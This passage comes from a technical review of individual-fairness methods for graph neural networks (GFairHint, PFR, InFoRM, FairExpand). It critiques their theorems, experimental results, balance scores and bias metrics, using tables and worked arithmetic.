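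A theorem in *GFairHint* states that the hints are individually fair, but it assumes most of what it proves. It defines the distance between two hints as 1 − σ(v_i · v_j) and assumes that training has made this small for every linked pair. That quantity can be close to zero even when the hints differ greatly. For example, (10, 0) and (1, 5) have a dot product of 10, which gives a "distance" of 0.00005. The theorem does not cover the final predictions, which also depend on the ordinary network.

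Xu and colleagues tested GFairHint on the Crime and Communities data, with a fairness graph built from residents' ratings, as in Lahoti and colleagues' test. They added a network by joining neighbourhoods in the same or adjacent counties. The consistency scores below are calculated on the fairness graph. GAT is a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbouring node.

| GNN | Consistency: plain / PFR / InFoRM / GFairHint | Accuracy: plain / PFR / InFoRM / GFairHint |
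|---|---|---|
| GCN | 54.8 / 52.2 / 56.8 / 62.8 | 73.8 / 71.5 / 72.9 / 75.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 62.1 / 56.8 / 60.9 / 62.3 | 82.2 / 80.2 / 79.1 / 80.6 |
| GAT | 55.2 / 54.1 / 53.4 / 64.0 | 73.7 / 73.8 / 71.4 / 75.3 |

PFR lowered consistency with all three GNNs, although it had raised consistency on the same data without a network. This is probably because averaging over the network mixes each neighbourhood's representation with those of nearby places, whatever their ratings. The drop in consistency is stronger evidence against preprocessing with PFR than the tests on citation networks, because the edges came from outside the data and the score used those same edges.

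GFairHint's lead is less impressive than it looks. Its fairness graph covers the same nodes as the network, and Xu and colleagues held out only 7.5% of its edges. The hint for a test neighbourhood therefore probably reflects that neighbourhood's own rating, which is also used to calculate the consistency score. PFR, by contrast, can be applied to neighbourhoods that nobody has rated.

The choice of GNN mattered about as much as the fairness method. Replacing the GCN with GraphSAGE raised consistency by 7.3 points and accuracy by 8.3, while adding GFairHint to the GCN raised them by 8.0 and 1.6. Adding GFairHint to GraphSAGE barely changed consistency and lowered accuracy.

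GFairHint did better on networks where similarity came from features. With a GCN on ArXiv, a large citation network, it raised NDCG@10 from 75.0 to 81.9, and combining it with REDRESS gave 85.5. Accuracy stayed between 69.8% and 70.6%. But the fairness graph linked each paper to the papers with the most similar features, and NDCG@10 measures how well the outputs recover those same papers, so the hint gives the model much of the information it needs to score well.

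PFR ran out of memory on ArXiv, which has 90,941 training nodes. Xu and colleagues say that PFR needs the full table of similarities and its eigenvectors. A table for that many nodes has 8.3 billion entries, or about 66 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Linear PFR does not need to store this table, because its matrix has one row per feature and ArXiv has only 128 features. An implementation could add up that matrix edge by edge from a sparse fairness graph, so the failure shows a limit of the software that Xu and colleagues used.

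### What a missing judgement means

In *FairExpand*, Salganik and colleagues give two reasons why an owner may not know how similar every pair is. Calculating every similarity in a large network takes a lot of computing power, and asking experts costs money. The methods handle pairs with unknown similarity differently.

In InFoRM, an unknown pair has S_ij = 0 and adds nothing to the penalty, so the method still runs but does not directly constrain people without a known pair. With 50 known pairs, it directly constrains at most 100 people. REDRESS needs a complete ranking of other people by their similarity to each person. If unknown pairs count as zero, it ranks everyone who has not been compared with a person below everyone who has, even though some of them may be more similar to that person. GFairHint's edge predictor treats pairs without an edge as examples of dissimilar people, so it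 can push apart the representations of two people whom nobody has compared.

Like InFoRM, PFR ignores missing pairs, but the projection it learns applies to everyone, including people nobody has judged. This is why a few hundred judgements could be enough in Lahoti and colleagues' artificial data.

### Filling in the missing similarities

*FairExpand* (2025) keeps InFoRM's penalty and tries to predict the missing similarities. In each round, a GNN trains on the ordinary prediction loss plus the penalty for the pairs known so far. A second GNN then uses the first GNN's outputs to estimate which other pairs are similar, and the method adds some of those pairs to the list. The first GNN continues training with the longer list in the next round.

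The second GNN treats a missing pair as unlabelled instead of dissimilar, which avoids GFairHint's problem. But with so few known pairs, it tended to select new pairs only among people who were already in a known pair, and gave all other pairs a probability of 0.5. Salganik and colleagues therefore choose a fifth of the new pairs at random, which in their experiments meant two of the ten pairs added in each of 15 rounds.

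The predicted pairs add no new information about who deserves similar treatment, because they come from the outputs of the model that the owner wants to correct. If averaging has separated A from C, their outputs differ, and the second GNN is less likely to link them.

Salganik and colleagues tested the method on six networks, starting with only 20 or 50 known pairs. They computed the true similarities from node features and drew the known pairs from those whose similarity exceeded a threshold. The balance score in the last column combines F1 and bias.

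| Network | F1: plain / PFR / InFoRM / FairExpand | Bias: plain / PFR / InFoRM / FairExpand | Balance: PFR / InFoRM / FairExpand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor | 0.92 / 0.46 / 0.88 / 0.78 | 32,624 / 21 / 8,021 / 2,780 | 0.64 / 0.81 / 0.84 |
| Amazon | 0.93 / 0.39 / 0.85 / 0.81 | 62,277 / 33 / 8,982 / 5,712 | 0.60 / 0.69 / 0.73 |
| Flickr | 0.51 / 0.44 / 0.38 / 0.42 | 10,506 / 26 / 906 / 41 | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.88 |
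| PubMed | 0.87 / 0.55 / 0.86 / 0.86 | 2,094 / 1.7 / 1,526 / 1,425 | 0.74 / 0.71 / 0.75 |
| Cora | 0.86 / 0.37 / 0.85 / 0.85 | 360 / 0.00 / 239 / 261 | 0.60 / 0.72 / 0.73 |
| CiteSeer | 0.76 / 0.24 / 0.75 / 0.76 | 111 / 0.00 / 126 / 77 | 0.51 / 0.70 / 0.78 |

FairExpand had the best balance between bias and F1 on five networks and was a close second to PFR on Flickr. Its clearest gain was on CiteSeer, where it cut bias by 31% and kept the plain model's F1. On Coauthor it cut bias by 91%, but F1 fell by 14 points.

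### How the balance score ranks the methods

The balance score is

0.7 × (share of F1 kept) + 0.3 × (share of bias removed),

with both shares measured against the plain GCN and kept between 0 and 1. The plain GCN would score 0.70 because it keeps all of its F1 and removes no bias. On Cora, PFR keeps 43% of the F1 and removes all of the bias, so it scores 0.7 × 0.43 + 0.3 = 0.60. By this standard, using PFR on Cora is worse than doing nothing about fairness, and FairExpand's 0.73 is slightly better than doing nothing.

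That order depends on the weights. If F1 had a weight of 0.56 or less, PFR would rank ahead of FairExpand on Cora, based on the average results in the table. Few owners would want that outcome, because a model can reach zero bias by giving every node the same output. FairExpand may have done something close to this on Flickr, though it still scored 0.88. Its F1 was 0.42 with almost no variation between runs, and its bias was close to zero, as one would expect if it put nearly every user in the same class.

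The published balance scores also do not always match the published averages. For InFoRM on Amazon, the averages give

0.7 × 0.85/0.93 + 0.3 × (1 − 8,982/62,277) = 0.90,

while the published score is 0.69. Recalculating both methods' scores in this way puts InFoRM ahead of FairExpand on Coauthor (0.90 against 0.87), Amazon (0.90 against 0.88) and Cora (0.79 against 0.77). Averaging over separate runs could explain small differences, but hardly one of 0.21. The result for Cora is also uncertain because the paper's test of separate components gives InFoRM's penalty a bias of 295 there instead of 239, which would put it just behind FairExpand.

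### What the bias measure rewards

InFoRM's bias grows with the square of the outputs' scale. Multiplying every output by c gives

Tr((cY)ᵀL_S(cY)) = c² Tr(YᵀL_S Y),

so outputs ten times as large have 100 times the bias, even if the model ranks and classifies everyone exactly as before.

An owner could raise the balance score without making any decision fairer. Suppose the owner averages each node's class probabilities from a plain GCN with a uniform distribution. This halves all the differences between nodes but leaves each node's most likely class unchanged. The bias falls by 75%, F1 stays the same, and the balance score is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.925, which is higher than any score in the table.

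The scale of a model's outputs may explain some strange bias results. On Coauthor, GFairHint kept an F1 of 0.91, but its bias was 657,745, about 20 times that of the plain GCN. Outputs 4.5 times as large would be enough to produce that difference. PFR tends to have the opposite problem. Its constraint favours directions in which people barely differ, so its outputs are small, and small outputs have a small bias. Dividing the bias by the overall spread of the outputs would remove the effect of scale, much as the constraint in He and Niyogi's method does. NDCG@10 and GDIF do not change when all outputs shrink by the same factor, which is one reason they can give different results from InFoRM's measure.

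Another problem is that the test counted barely similar pairs. Salganik and colleagues drew Cora's known pairs from those with a similarity above 0.4, which included only 177 of about 1.3 million training pairs. But they measured bias by summing the squared differences between outputs over all pairs of test nodes, weighted by similarity. A pair with a similarity of 0.9 and outputs 0.1 apart adds 0.009 to the sum, while 100 pairs with a similarity of 0.05 and outputs 1 apart add 5 in total. Most of the bias on Cora therefore probably comes from weakly similar papers, which a good classifier often has to separate, so low bias partly reflects poor classification.

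This would also explain why the random pairs helped so much. On Coauthor, choosing all new pairs by predicted similarity gave a bias of 5,141. Replacing a fifth of them with random pairs cut it to 2,780, while F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.78. Salganik and colleagues attribute the improvement to wider coverage, since between 42% and 62% of the nodes in the final similarity graph were new. But pulling random nodes together also makes all outputs more alike, which lowers a bias measure that counts nearly every pair. A version that added only random pairs would show how much the predictions contribute.

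PFR was also at a disadvantage in the comparison. Salganik and colleagues ran it with the settings its inventors had chosen for other data, but set FairExpand's learning rate, layer size and number of known pairs separately for each network. PFR also did not use the network's ties, so its low F1 does not reflect the effect of its fairness penalty alone.

In another test, they used half of the features to define similarity and the other half to train the models. This is closer to PFR's purpose, because the known pairs carry information that the model lacks. They conclude that FairExpand still reduced bias more than the other methods, but PFR's bias was lower on all six networks. PFR's F1 was again poor, at 0.44 on Coauthor against FairExpand's 0.86. On Flickr, however, PFR did better on both measures, with an F1 of 0.43 and a bias of 24, compared with 0.42 and 932 for FairExpand.
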